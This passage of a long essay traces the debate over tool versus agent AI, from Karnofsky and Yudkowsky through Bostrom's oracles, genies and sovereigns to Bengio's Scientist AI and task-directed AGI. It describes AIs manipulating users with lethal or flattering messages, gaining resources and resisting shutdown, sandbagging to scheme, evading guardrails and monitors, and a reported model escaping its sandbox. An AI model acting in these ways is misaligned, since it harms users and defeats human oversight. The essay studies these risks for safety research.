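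Yudkowsky then borrowed an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur. A patient asks the program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. Surgery costs $20,000 and works 90% of the time, while a drug costs $500 and works 40% of the time. The program also evaluates messages it could give the patient, including one that he will soon die, unavoidably, with 99.999% certainty. It predicts that the patient will believe this message and kill himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost in 100% of cases. The message therefore ranks above both treatments, and it is accurate because reading it leads to his death.

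Changing how the program scores answers produces other failures. If it scores them by how good the result is for the patient, a useful lie can score higher than the truth. If it scores them by how happy he is, the highest-scoring answer may be one that persuades him to take drugs.

*What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, a LessWrong discussion, contains a defence against this example. The defender thought that the deadly message still came from an agent's design, and that a true tool would choose an answer separately from choosing how to present it. Karnofsky's sketch does this. The loop scores treatments and a fixed display shows the winner, so the program never compares wordings. But a fixed display may be useless when the plan is beyond human understanding, and a program that works out which explanation people will understand is again choosing words for their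 effect. The defender also admitted that each extra condition for being a tool makes it less likely that most powerful AIs will be tools.

Yudkowsky's third point was that nobody should blame the Institute for ignoring tools, since they were not an obvious solution. He named several well-known researchers and writers who had thought about AI without arriving at the idea. He also gave good counterexamples to Karnofsky's claim that nearly all software advises and waits: computers reallocate memory without asking, cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the programs that make suggestions because those are the ones they interact with.

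Finally, Yudkowsky argued that the world needs full-time specialists in Friendly AI, because only they could judge whether a tool was safer than an agent. They would need to know exactly what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion, and he admitted that he had made little progress in stating this precisely. As for the 90% chance of disaster, he asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that 100 capable people would all miss something, since human values are complicated but not infinitely so.

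### The exchange in the comments

Karnofsky replied under the post with a more precise proposal based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every program that could be generating its observations and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it in full, so Karnofsky suggested taking a workable approximation, having it compute the best policy, and printing the policy in readable form instead of carrying it out. People would ask what effects the policy would have, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and then put it into practice by other means. They would automate more of the process only after many successful rounds. He asked Yudkowsky whether this wasn't better than developing a theory of Friendliness before anyone had a working AGI.

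Yudkowsky answered that AIXI couldn't represent the goal. It maximises a quantity in its own sensory input, such as a reward signal, and nobody knew how to give it a goal about things in the outside world. Its predictions also come from a huge mixture of programs. One might describe the world in terms of atoms and another in terms of giant moving paperclips, so there would be nothing a person could read.

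He also doubted that a fixed procedure could answer questions about effects. Suppose there are two plans for rescuing someone's grandmother from a burning house, and one of them destroys her music collection. Every plan has countless effects, so a usable answer has to leave most of them out. An AI that doesn't know that music matters to her may leave out the loss of the collection. I think this is the most serious difficulty for Karnofsky's approach, because people were supposed to use the tool to find out what an AI with a given utility function would do before they had worked out how to specify human values.

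Karnofsky accepted that these were real problems but said that software developers regularly solve them. He pointed out that Google Maps doesn't think like a person either, yet people understand the route it displays. Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps is far simpler than a brain, and that even the program that won the Netflix Prize for recommending films was a blend of 107 algorithms whose recommendations were hard to explain. He hoped to keep parts of a Friendly AI readable for its programmers, and expected this to be perhaps 30% of the total difficulty.

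Karnofsky asked for cases in which developers couldn't build, inspect and adjust, but had to prove safety first. One commenter suggested cryptographic software and the space shuttle's navigation code. Another pointed out that cryptographers' proofs also fail, for example when an attacker learns a secret key by timing the computer's operations. Karnofsky found it plausible that AGI would need different methods from ordinary software, but he still didn't see why those methods should start with a proof.

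### Gwern's argument that tools turn into agents

Even if somebody builds a safe tool, people may want to turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents*, a post from July 2014, argues that when a user asks for the best plan within the available resources, those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may well be to put the AI in charge.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern made a much longer case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that agents would beat tools both as products and as learners. The economic argument starts with Amdahl's law, which limits how much improving one part of a process can speed up the whole. If a person takes up a share *h* of the time, no improvement to the machine can make the process more than 1/*h* times as fast. With *h* at one half, the limit is twice the present speed. By this argument, a trading firm that keeps a person in the loop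 will lose to one that doesn't.

People may also contribute little as the machines improve. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of programs, strong players first chose most of the moves themselves and later picked among the program's suggestions. From around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square. He also used Karnofsky's favourite example, Google Maps, against him, arguing that people who open it want to be at their destination and that directions are only a substitute for that.

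The argument about learning is that a system learns faster if it can choose what to look at or try. Suppose a program has to find the point on a line where the right answer changes from "no" to "yes". With random examples, it needs roughly 100 to get within 1% of the line's length. If it can always ask about the middle of the remaining stretch, it needs about seven. For an allowed error of ε, the number of examples grows with 1/ε for a passive learner and with log(1/ε) for one that chooses. Gwern's best-known case is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which reached professional level by predicting the moves in human games and became superhuman by playing against itself.

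He added what he called a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to hold back, and it concerns performance rather than safety.

Gwern's idea of an action is also very broad, and includes a neural network's choice of which part of an image to examine or how long to spend on a problem. Karnofsky's tool could do all of this and still leave every decision about the outside world to its user. Only cases in which a system has to experiment on the world to learn about it count against Karnofsky, and he had allowed for some of these when he discussed data collection. I find the economic argument stronger, because it holds even if tools are as intelligent as agents.

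### Tools and agents in 2026

AI companies have mostly done what Gwern expected. When the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit for safer AI, in June 2025, TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* described OpenAI and Google as investing heavily in agents to create virtual employees. In January 2026, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución*, Bengio acknowledged that most leading laboratories were still betting on autonomous agents, under pressure to make quick profits and cut costs. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, adds that users want agents. These critics of agents might exaggerate the danger of agents, but they have little reason to invent the demand for them.

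The evidence on learning is more mixed. Companies first train their models to predict text from an enormous fixed collection, which is close to Karnofsky's picture of a program that takes its data as given. They then reward the models for good answers, or for series of actions that solve a math or programming problem. TIME reports that the best score on a test of real software problems rose from 2% at the start of 2024 to 71.7% that December. That fits Gwern's argument, though other things about the models changed in the same year. A company can do this training on practice problems without letting the model act in the outside world, so customers' demand for finished work, rather than the training, explains why companies sell agents.

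Many people still use AI by asking a chatbot a question and reading the answer, which resembles using a tool. But companies train chatbots partly on whether people approve of the answers, which rewards wording for its effect on the reader. This can lead to flattery, a much milder version of the message to the patient. Karnofsky wanted a fixed display to prevent wording from being chosen for its effect.

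### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, February 2025) revived the idea of a powerful AI without goals by proposing a "Scientist AI". One part of the system generates theories that would explain the available observations, and the other answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions, weighted by how probable each theory is. Suppose one theory has a 70% probability and implies a 10% chance that a new chemical is toxic, while a rival theory has a 30% probability and implies an 80% chance. The system would answer 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 31%, whereas a system that used only the more probable theory would answer 10%.

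The proposed Scientist AI could help human researchers, act as a guardrail that checks what other AIs are about to do, and help people build smarter AIs safely. The last use is close to Karnofsky's hope that a tool AI would solve Friendly AI.

Karnofsky thought leaving out the instruction to act was enough to keep a system from having goals, but Bengio and his colleagues think goals can arise unplanned in training, either because a model imitates people, who have goals, or because it learns to seek approval. So they want to design the training to prevent this. Their system also estimates what is true, whereas Karnofsky's tool searches for the action that best serves the user's aim.

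They also have an answer to the patient's case. The system can predict what would happen if it didn't exist or had no effect. If the patient's chance of dying soon is 5% without the message and nearly 100% with it, the system would report 5%, and the forecast that brings about the death would no longer count as accurate.

In July 2026 LawZero published a more mathematical version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The method starts by labelling the training data. Most text is labelled "someone claimed X" instead of "X", so that the predictor treats human statements as evidence to explain rather than behaviour to copy. The training never rewards a prediction for what happens after somebody uses it, which Bengio, Richardson and colleagues call "consequence invariance".

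Separate code, which people can audit, handles any actions and controls whether the system releases an answer. It withholds the answer if giving it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by more than a threshold α, compared with giving no answer. For example, if answering would raise the chance of harm from 1% to 3%, the log-odds would rise by ln(0.03/0.97) − ln(0.01/0.99), or about 1.1. With α set at 1, the system would give no answer.

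The main theorem puts a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. To get harmful answers past the guardrail, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. According to the argument, such predictors are a tiny fraction of all possible ones, and nothing in the training favours them. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents this as a case of accuracy and safety supporting each other.

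The theorem depends on that assumption about coordination, and it doesn't cover honest mistakes. If a tool wrongly predicts that a protein is harmless, that single error might be enough to cause harm. The guarantee is also relative to what the data support, so a hazard that the data don't reveal could go undetected. Much of the argument depends on the labelling, but Bengio and colleagues give only a list of requirements for it, not a finished algorithm.

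Tallinn's 2011 objection still applies. Bengio and his colleagues accept that someone could misuse an honest predictor or make it part of an agent. They would put the guardrail around any such agent, but another developer could leave it out. According to Infobae, Bengio thinks the technical work needs strong governance alongside it, because even a safe method could fall into the wrong hands.

Cost is another obstacle. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported that LawZero launched with $30 million in funding and just over a dozen researchers. Bengio said that a guardrail had to be at least as smart as the agent it monitored, and he hoped that a demonstration would persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training on the scale of the leading models. The companies may be more willing to pay for a guardrail than for a replacement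 for their agents. An automatic check takes much less time than a human one, so it would preserve more of the speed that, on Gwern's argument, makes agents worth having.

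## Bostrom's oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools and asked which would be safest to build. The book came out on 3 July 2014, according to the Oxford Martin School's page for *Superintelligence* (2014), but the first three names were already in Tallinn's 2011 emails to Karnofsky. Armstrong also used them around 2012 in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, where he contrasted oracles with "genies" that try to grant their owners' wishes and with sovereign AI that follows its own goals. Bostrom took the fourth type from Karnofsky, who had argued for tools alone and whose 2012 post Bostrom cites in an endnote. In another endnote, Bostrom warned readers not to take the names seriously as analogies.

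### Which safety methods fit which machine

The chapter before this one is about the control problem, which is how to keep a superintelligence from harming the people who built it. Bostrom sorted the possible methods into two families. Capability control limits what the system can do, for instance by isolating it from the outside world, which he called "boxing". Motivation selection shapes the system's goals, for instance by keeping them so modest that it has little reason to interfere with the world, which he called "domesticity".

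Bostrom thought ranking the methods and picking the best would be simplistic. Some can't be used together, and a weak method may be worth having if engineers can easily add it to a stronger one. The choice also depends on the type of machine, since engineers can't seal off a system whose job is to control things in the outside world. So he compared types of machine by the methods each would allow.

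| Caste | Boxing | Domesticity |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Fully applicable | Fully applicable |
| Genie | Partly, if it works inside a limited space | Partly applicable |
| Sovereign | Not applicable | Mostly not applicable |
| Tool | Perhaps, depending on the design | Not rated |

The castes differ much less in what people could achieve with them, because each can substitute for the others. A genie that receives only commands to answer questions is in effect an oracle. An oracle can give its users step-by-step instructions for whatever a genie would have done, or write the source code for a genie. Even an oracle that answers only yes or no could provide the code if someone asked about each bit in turn.

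### One request, four machines

Suppose a health minister wants to end malaria. If she has an oracle, she asks it how, and it gives her a plan, perhaps a genetic change that stops mosquitoes from carrying the parasite. The oracle does nothing more. Her officials decide whether to trust the plan, and they or their contractors carry it out. They can stop at any point or ask the oracle another question.

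A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. The minister orders it to end malaria, and it does the research, breeds the mosquitoes and releases them. She decides what to command and decides again when the genie has finished. Bostrom considered two ways of giving the user more decisions. A "genie-with-a-preview" would predict the most important results of a command and ask the user to confirm it. A genie could also work in stages and let the user review each one.

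A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world and pursue broad, possibly very long-range aims, so the minister doesn't need to ask it for anything. If its designers gave it the aim of improving human welfare, it might end malaria in its first week, or leave it until later because it had found something more urgent. The designers made the human decisions earlier, when they chose its aims and switched it on.

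A tool shows the minister a list of options, such as bed nets, vaccines and altered mosquitoes, with the predicted cost and effects of each. She picks one and her officials carry it out, so humans make decisions at the same points as with an oracle. Bostrom defined a tool as a system not designed to pursue goals, whereas an oracle may be an agent whose goal is to answer well.

Because the tool differs from the other castes in this way, Katja Grace thought two scales were involved. In *Superintelligence 15*, from December 2014, she added a scale of goal-directedness to the scale of oversight. Even with two scales, tools belonged in two places, and an oracle could be a kind of tool or a tightly restricted genie. Her scales also allowed for an "autonomous tool", a type Bostrom had not named, which runs without supervision but pursues no goals. Her example was a program that continually reads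 scientific papers and writes accurate popular books about them. She also pointed out that "sovereign" sounds grander than it is, since the term would include an AI that did an office job and didn't take over the world.

When the reading group reached the section on tools a week later, one participant wanted to drop the castes. He expected real systems to differ along many dimensions, and thought people should discuss how much restriction a given level of capability requires. This is a reasonable objection to the castes as a description of future AI. It weakens Bostrom's comparison less, because a few clear cases are enough to show that some safety methods are incompatible with some jobs.

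### What makes an oracle attractive

Bostrom thought an oracle's goal could be comparatively simple. The oracle should answer truthfully, without manipulating anyone, and otherwise have little effect on the world. Its designers could require it to work from a stored copy of the internet and to stop after a fixed number of computational steps. Armstrong had similarly observed that political and religious groups with opposed values would disagree about what a safe autonomous AI should do, but could all agree on what a safe oracle was.

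An oracle that aims to be as accurate as possible over all the questions it will ever receive has a reason to manipulate its users into asking easier ones. Bostrom proposed giving the oracle the goal of answering only one question accurately. The operators would load the question before starting the program, which would end as soon as it answered. They would reset the machine before asking another question.

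He had no such solution for what he called an ontological crisis. The designers would have to define "designated resources" or "impact" in terms of the objects they believed in, such as computers. Scientists once believed in phlogiston, a substance supposedly released when things burn, but later abandoned the idea. A superintelligence might find that some present-day categories are just as mistaken. It would then have to apply the intent of its instructions to a new picture of the world, because their literal wording might no longer refer to anything.

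An oracle could be useful even if nobody trusted it. A mathematician who can't find a proof can often check one mechanically, so it doesn't matter where the proof came from. When checking every answer would take too much work, people can check a random sample. If an oracle gives false answers 1% of the time, the chance that 300 randomly chosen answers are all correct is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding no errors in 300 answers is therefore fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 1%, even if the oracle has given thousands of answers. But this works only for questions that people can check. A deceptive oracle could answer those correctly and lie about the rest.

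Bostrom suggested building several oracles with slightly different code and information, and releasing an answer only if they all gave it. Oracles that can't communicate would find it hard to settle on the same lie, because a question has many possible false answers and only one true one. He admitted in an endnote that this fails if they all make the same mistake, for example because their designers gave them all the same faulty definition of a good answer. The method is harder to use with genies, because there may be many good ways to carry out a command. Many different sequences of actions would end malaria about equally well, for example, so two honest genies might well disagree.

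### Why a genie is close to a sovereign

A genie seems safer than a sovereign because it waits for orders. Bostrom argued that most of this advantage disappears on inspection.

Bostrom started with the kind of genie people would want. A genie that followed its commands literally, and was powerful enough to overcome all opposition, might kill everyone the first time somebody used it. If it were told to end malaria, the quickest way might be to kill every human the parasite could infect. A safe genie therefore has to act on a reasonable interpretation of what the user meant, as a very good butler would. Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, give a small example of a command followed literally, in which an AI agent got somebody into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's bookings.

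A genie that understands its user this well could often predict the next command. Bostrom then imagined a sovereign whose final goal was to obey the spirit of the commands people would have given if they had built a genie. It would do what the genie would have done, and it could ask people questions whenever their answers would help. Unlike the sovereign, the genie waits for a command, but waiting seems to add little if both already know what the command will be.

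Bostrom argued that people can stop a genie by telling it to stop only if the failure is benign, meaning that the genie still wants to do as it's told. For example, a minister who has told a genie to end malaria might see it draining a wetland she wanted to keep. She can call it off if the failure is benign, but if ending malaria has become the genie's final goal, it will ignore her. Designers might try to make disobedience impossible, but a genie with that goal could then try to prevent anyone from issuing a new command.

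A preview doesn't separate genies from sovereigns either, because designers who could give one to a genie could also give one to a sovereign. Grace doubted that previews would help much. A preview can't cover the whole future, so the AI has to choose what to mention. If it has misunderstood what people value and doesn't know it, it will leave out the detail that would have alarmed them. A preview helps only when the AI suspects that people might object to something but isn't sure.

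Bostrom's argument is strongest for machines that already understand people almost perfectly and for machines with a malignant fault. It is weaker for genies with ordinary, correctable misunderstandings, because being able to say "stop" to them is very useful, and it is hard to know in advance how many failures would be of that kind. Even in Bostrom's own comparison, people can partly limit a genie's goals but mostly can't limit a sovereign's. A genie can finish a task such as ending malaria, but a sovereign's open-ended mandate has no end point. Yudkowsky later based his own version of the genie on limited tasks.

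Bostrom also saw little advantage in a genie over an oracle. People might confine a genie to a sealed space and let it build things there, but he doubted that any wall would hold a superintelligence with tools and materials. Even if one did, an oracle could supply a blueprint for people to inspect before building the same thing themselves. Using a genie instead would save some time but rule out the strongest forms of boxing. He called the genie a compromise between the oracle and the sovereign, and thought it might have many of the disadvantages of both.

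### How a search could turn a tool into an agent

Karnofsky had thought that software without an instruction to act would have no goals. Bostrom agreed that this idea was appealing, since nothing in Excel would try to take over the world if it were cleverer. But he doubted that the idea would hold for software with general intelligence.

Bostrom first asked why ordinary software is safe. Programs often don't do what their programmers intended, but most are too weak for their failures to matter much. The exceptions he found were programs connected to something powerful. In 1979 a computer fault led the American air defence command to report a full-scale Soviet attack, and in 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile that didn't exist. If ordinary software is safe because it is weak, it is a poor model for a safe superintelligence.

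Bostrom also considered avoiding general intelligence by writing a separate program for every job. He thought there were too many jobs, and that they would change before anyone had finished writing the programs. A useful substitute for general intelligence would have to learn new tasks by itself, which requires general intelligence.

His main argument is about how such a system would find its answers. In traditional programming, a person understands the task and writes each step. When nobody knows the steps, the programmer can instead write a test for success and let the machine search for something that passes it. A simple spam filter adjusts a few numbers in a design that people have made, while a more advanced one finds which features of an email matter. In the extreme case, people supply only the test, and the machine works out everything else.

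One danger is that the search finds an answer that passes the test in a way nobody intended. The danger remains even if the machine only displays the answer, because people may follow the plan without seeing what is wrong with it. Bostrom granted that they might notice the flaw. They could also build a second tool to examine the first one's plans, but then they would have to trust the second tool.

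The other danger comes while the machine is still searching. Searching well for a malaria cure means choosing which areas to explore first, what data to collect and how to use the available computers. A sophisticated program would therefore plan its search, and prefer plans that were likely to succeed in the time available. Suppose it has a 60% chance of finding a cure on its present hardware and a 90% chance on ten times as much. A plan that begins by acquiring more computers then scores higher. So does a plan that prevents people from switching the program off halfway through. If the program carries out its best plan, it will gain resources and resist interruption, even though nobody gave it either goal.

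Bostrom supported this with experiments in which engineers used a process modelled on evolution to design electronic circuits. One search produced a circuit that could tell two frequencies apart without a clock, a part that engineers had thought necessary. The researchers estimated that the circuit was 10 to 100 times smaller than a human design would have been. Some of its essential components were not connected to the input or output, and worked through electromagnetic side effects. Another search, which had to make an oscillator without a capacitor, turned the circuit board into a crude radio that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers.

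These cases are good evidence that a search can pass a test in ways its designers did not foresee, but much weaker evidence that a search will start making plans about itself. Bostrom acknowledged that existing searches were far too weak to make such plans, and thought a program would probably need a model of the world about as rich as a human adult's to do so.

There is more relevant evidence now, though it comes from agents. According to Raghavan and Schneier, an unreleased model that OpenAI had given a hacking test in July 2026 got out of its isolated environment and broke into another company. This is close to the kind of plan Bostrom described, in which a system pursues a narrow task by seeking things outside it. But the model's task consisted of taking actions, so the incident doesn't show that a system that only displays results would do the same.

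Bostrom concluded that if powerful tools are likely to become agents by accident, people might do better to build an agent deliberately. They could keep its values separate from its beliefs, so that even if they couldn't foresee what it would come to believe, they would know where to look for its final goals and could use them to predict some of its behavior.

This conclusion depends on being able to build an agent whose goals people can read. AI companies now mostly train large neural networks, which don't store their goals in a separate, labelled part, whether the finished product answers questions or acts. Designing such a system openly as an agent gives up the passivity of a tool and gains little of the clarity that Bostrom wanted.

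### The reading group's defence of tools

Grace questioned whether a powerful tool had to search in the dangerous sense. For example, a machine might be given a plan and list the plan's major consequences. It would choose its words for their accuracy rather than their effect on the world, and it might produce them by transforming the data it received, without trying out many possibilities. She also thought, like the defender of tools in *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, that designers could avoid deception by separating the choice of a plan from the choice of how to present it. A plan that would produce many paperclips would then rank first even if it sounded terrible.

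Another participant pointed to constraint solvers, general-purpose programs that look for a solution satisfying a list of conditions. He could pause one in the middle of a search and predict exactly what it would do next, though not its final answer. He expected agents to emerge only from opaque methods, such as neural networks. That was a fair answer to Bostrom in 2014, but it applies only to a kind of AI that companies have since mostly chosen not to build. Someone later added that training a neural network is itself a search, and may find an agent whose goals differ from the ones the search was meant to serve.

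Several people said that the important feature of a tool is that it does nothing until somebody asks. This makes it safer between requests, but it doesn't address Bostrom's worry about the search, which begins after a request.

One defender accepted that the machine would have goals and proposed to restrict what it could do. The user would ask it to solve a problem using a fixed amount of energy, after which it would halt. That would be too little energy for the machine to work out how to trick anyone. A critic replied that it might pretend to fail at hard questions, get more energy, and use the extra to scheme. The defender then proposed making the machine produce a record of a random part of its computations, without being able to predict which part. If the record failed inspection, the operators would shut the machine down permanently. The critic then asked whether people could still spot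 deception in the record as the tasks became more complex, and the defender agreed that this was an open question.

*Tools versus agents*, a post on the same dispute, raises two doubts that would remain even if the restrictions worked. The first is that an agent is much more useful than a tool for plans that involve research, whereas Google Maps does well as a tool because finding a route takes no experiments. The second is that it may be impossible to develop a superintelligence without it having goals at some stage. If its developers failed to remove all of those goals afterwards, the tool would be an agent, and would use the people who followed its advice to do what it couldn't do itself.

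### Who gives the orders

Bostrom thought that if the danger came only from the machine, oracles would clearly be safest, followed by genies and then sovereigns. He changed his mind about this ranking when he considered the people in charge.

An oracle could give its operator what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate the world. A health minister who can ask it how to end malaria can also ask how to make the disease deadlier, or how to stay in office for life. Designers could make an oracle refuse any question if it predicted that answering would lead to a disaster, by some rough definition. They could also have it accept questions only from an authorised person, but that person might become corrupt or give in to blackmail. Genies carry the same risk of misuse by their operators.

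A sovereign, by contrast, could be built to give nobody special influence. Its designers could tell it to bring about whatever is fairest, and make it resist later attempts to change that aim. Since nobody would know in advance what fairness would require, nobody could be sure of gaining or losing by it. Bostrom compared this to John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what position they will have in it. He thought this might help rival groups to agree. He acknowledged in his summary that whoever designs the sovereign still has enormous power until it is switched on.

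The reading group also discussed this point. Clay Farris Naff, a writer on science and religion, imagined an aggressive narcissist in charge of an oracle or genie, and observed that such people are not rare. He thought this counted against the safe-looking oracle and in favour of an AI with enough autonomy to refuse an order to commit genocide. Another participant suggested requiring several people to agree before the AI did anything, as with the keys for launching a nuclear weapon, but worried that a capable AI could win over the keyholders one at a time.

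Grace was more concerned about competition, for much the same reason as Gwern. To avoid a catastrophe, people might accept the burden of approving an AI's decisions, but they could still lose to rivals whose AIs needed no approval.

Bostrom touched on the same subject in an endnote that compared the world economy to a weak genie. He could pay it to deliver a pizza but couldn't command it to deliver peace, because it resembled a crowd of genies with different masters. Making each genie stronger wouldn't help them cooperate. His comparison of castes, however, concerns one machine and its operator. He wrote that the safest type might depend on the conditions in which people used it, but he didn't work out how the ranking would change if the operator had a rival six months behind. His next chapter discusses worlds with several competing superintelligences, but it is organised by economic and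 political conditions instead of by caste.

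## From genies to task-directed AGI and pivotal acts

By the end of 2015, Yudkowsky was building a plan around the genie, one of Bostrom's castes. A careful project would use a genie-like AI for a limited but decisive job, which would give people time to solve the much harder problem of building a safe sovereign. In 2011, the Singularity Institute had meant to build the sovereign straight away.

Yudkowsky developed the idea on Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which he wrote many pages on AI alignment. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* credits Bostrom with the terms "genie" and "sovereign". The page has no date, but its comment thread includes a reply to Christiano dated 31 December 2015 (Yudkowsky, 2015). In March 2016, Yudkowsky wrote in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* that MIRI and related organisations had "recently become more interested" in technical work on such systems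 (Yudkowsky, 2016). He last edited a related page, on limiting an AI's powers, in February 2017.

Like Bostrom's classification, Arbital's *Strategic AGI typology* lists types of AI, but it groups them into classes "broad enough to correspond to different strategic scenarios". Two AIs belong in different classes if they can do different things, if people could build them only in different circumstances, or if they are desirable only under different assumptions. The sovereign became "autonomous AGI", and the genie became "task-directed AGI". The typology has no entry for Karnofsky's tool. The closest is probably an AI that doesn't modify itself and whose algorithms people fully understand.

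### Painting the cars pink

A task-directed AGI follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with a bounded amount of effort and resources. Bostrom's genie also waits for orders, but Bostrom didn't require them to be limited. Yudkowsky's example is an order to paint all the cars on Earth pink. The AI should paint the cars and stop, without filling the galaxies with tiny pink cars, painting everything in sight in case some of it counts as a car, or running over people standing in the way.

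Arbital gives several reasons to think such a system would be easier to align than a sovereign. It can ask its users questions before and during the task, provided it notices an ambiguity. It needs only enough power for the task, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as much as it could. The task also comes to an end. Explaining to an AI what counts as curing cancer, without killing patients or causing other harm, may be easier than explaining everything that people value. Arbital estimates that all this might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

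An AI with a limited goal won't necessarily limit its effort. Suppose the AI has to paint one car, and its utility function gives 1 if the car is pink and 0 if it isn't. An ordinary plan might succeed with a probability of 99%. A plan that also surrounds the car with guards and repainting robots might succeed with a probability of 99.99%, so an AI that maximises expected utility would choose the second plan. Telling the AI to accept any plan that scores above 95% doesn't solve the problem, because, as Yudkowsky pointed out, rewriting itself as a maximiser could also be an acceptable plan. He wanted "mild optimization", in which the AI does the job reasonably well, stops, and has no inclination to build something that tries harder, but nobody knew how to specify this.

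Telling the AI what the task is raises other difficulties. If an AI learns that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and 4, 14 and 28 don't, it could conclude that the category is all odd numbers. A more conservative AI would choose a simple rule that covers fewer numbers, such as the primes from 3 to 19. Likewise, an AI that has learned a narrow idea of a burrito from twenty good ones may make another very like them without anyone having to warn it about poison. Yudkowsky also wanted an abort button that would stop everything the AI had started, including any tiny machines it had released.

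The AI also has to learn about the object rather than the evidence for it. If one person holds up strawberries while another presses a button to confirm each one, "strawberry" and "whatever makes him press the button" fit the examples equally well. Christiano, commenting on the page, recalled a robot that was supposed to put a block in a slot. Instead, it held the block far from the slot, in a position where the block appeared to its cameras to be in the slot. As he remembered it, the engineers solved this by also giving the system the positions of the robot's joints.

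Bostrom's worry about tools that acquire more computers applies here too, and designers would have to remove the incentive to acquire them in many parts of the system. In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky preferred an AI that never runs a dangerous search to one whose search people trust to return a safe answer. But he warned that an AI may be able to work out a forbidden skill from more general ones.

Yudkowsky thought researchers who began with task-directed AGI, the easier case, would overlook problems. He thought they should first list everything that could go wrong with a sovereign, then check which of those problems a task-directed AGI makes easier.

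### Christiano's pseudo-genie

Christiano doubted that keeping people in charge of each task was worthwhile. If every medium-term or long-term decision needs a human, and the human needs advice from other AIs whose decisions also need humans, the work could grow exponentially. A genie that waited for all this would be at a great disadvantage against competitors.

Christiano proposed removing most of the human work by replacing a genie that is safe when it consults people with a "pseudo-genie" that consults them only occasionally. The rest of the time, the pseudo-genie predicts what they would have said and acts on the prediction. His weak claim was that the pseudo-genie could fail catastrophically only if the original genie would have done so or if a prediction was wrong. He also thought wrong predictions would mostly be harmless, because an AI doesn't need a subtle understanding of human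 values to predict that its user won't order his own death.

Yudkowsky accepted the weak claim with some caveats, but he expected the predictions to fail where they mattered most. He imagined ten barrels that a person can look into and the AI can't. The first nine hold red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The AI reasonably predicts "red" for the tenth, which holds white balls. Small errors could also add up. Suppose a user would raise a vital objection about once every hundred rounds. The most likely response in any one round is no objection, so an AI that always predicts the most likely response will predict no objection in all hundred. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Christiano could reply that a good predictor would keep track of the whole sequence, but an AI with only a partial understanding of people might not.

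They also disagreed about whether a limited task was much easier to specify. Yudkowsky thought that an AI could make a burrito with few side effects, and report any large ones it expected, without being able to predict what people would think of AI-made burritos in the long run. Christiano doubted that an AI could avoid harm without predicting what its user would regard as harm. He wanted AIs to learn most of the requirements on Yudkowsky's list from human judgements. If he was right, task-directed AGI would be much less of a shortcut, because it would need much of the knowledge about people that it was supposed to do without.

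### What counts as pivotal

A safe AI that can paint cars won't stop somebody else from building an unsafe superintelligence. Yudkowsky therefore needed a limited task that would still change the outcome. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In practice, this means an action that secures a win or drastically raises the chance of one. Until an edit in late 2021, the page also counted catastrophes as pivotal, so it still had the broader definition when Wei Dai linked to it in 2019.

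Arbital calls "pivotal act" a "guarded" term, meaning that people will be tempted to stretch it. Curing cancer, proving the Riemann hypothesis and making a billion dollars do not qualify. Even if a mathematical discovery helped with alignment, it would be one contribution among many to a large field. The page compares AI development to dealing a deck of cards until an ace turns up, where a red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace is a bad one. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal, but one that raises it from 50% to 51% is not, though it is very welcome.

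This standard excludes many of the safest machines. Suppose an oracle can only prove theorems people have chosen in advance, and another program checks each proof and then discards it, so users learn only that the theorem has a proof. Such an oracle could hardly deceive anyone, but nobody had found a way to save the world with it. The page lists Google Maps, Karnofsky's favourite example, as an AI that is absolutely safe but useless for any pivotal act. Yudkowsky wanted to find a pivotal act that would allow an AI to be much safer because it did that act rather than certain others. An answer has to specify both a machine and its use, which Bostrom's comparison of castes did not do.

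The candidate pivotal acts on Arbital include making people far more intelligent, uploading people and running them at high speed, and preventing all hostile superintelligences from arising. The upload plan closely resembles the route through brain emulation that Wei Dai had suggested to Armstrong, but it uses a genie instead of an oracle. Nothing on the page shows that Yudkowsky got the idea from Wei Dai.

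### Fifty researchers in a computer

In the upload plan, a task-directed AGI builds a device that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. Together they do 500,000 researcher-years of work in a calendar year, or 50,000 if they run at 1,000 times normal speed. If the project is only one week ahead of its competitors, each researcher at the higher speed has about 190 years to think and check the results. Experiments in the outside world wouldn't go faster, so the gain is greatest for theory.

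The uploads might still fail to solve alignment, but Arbital counts the act as pivotal because without it the same fifty people would be racing at the same speed as everyone else.

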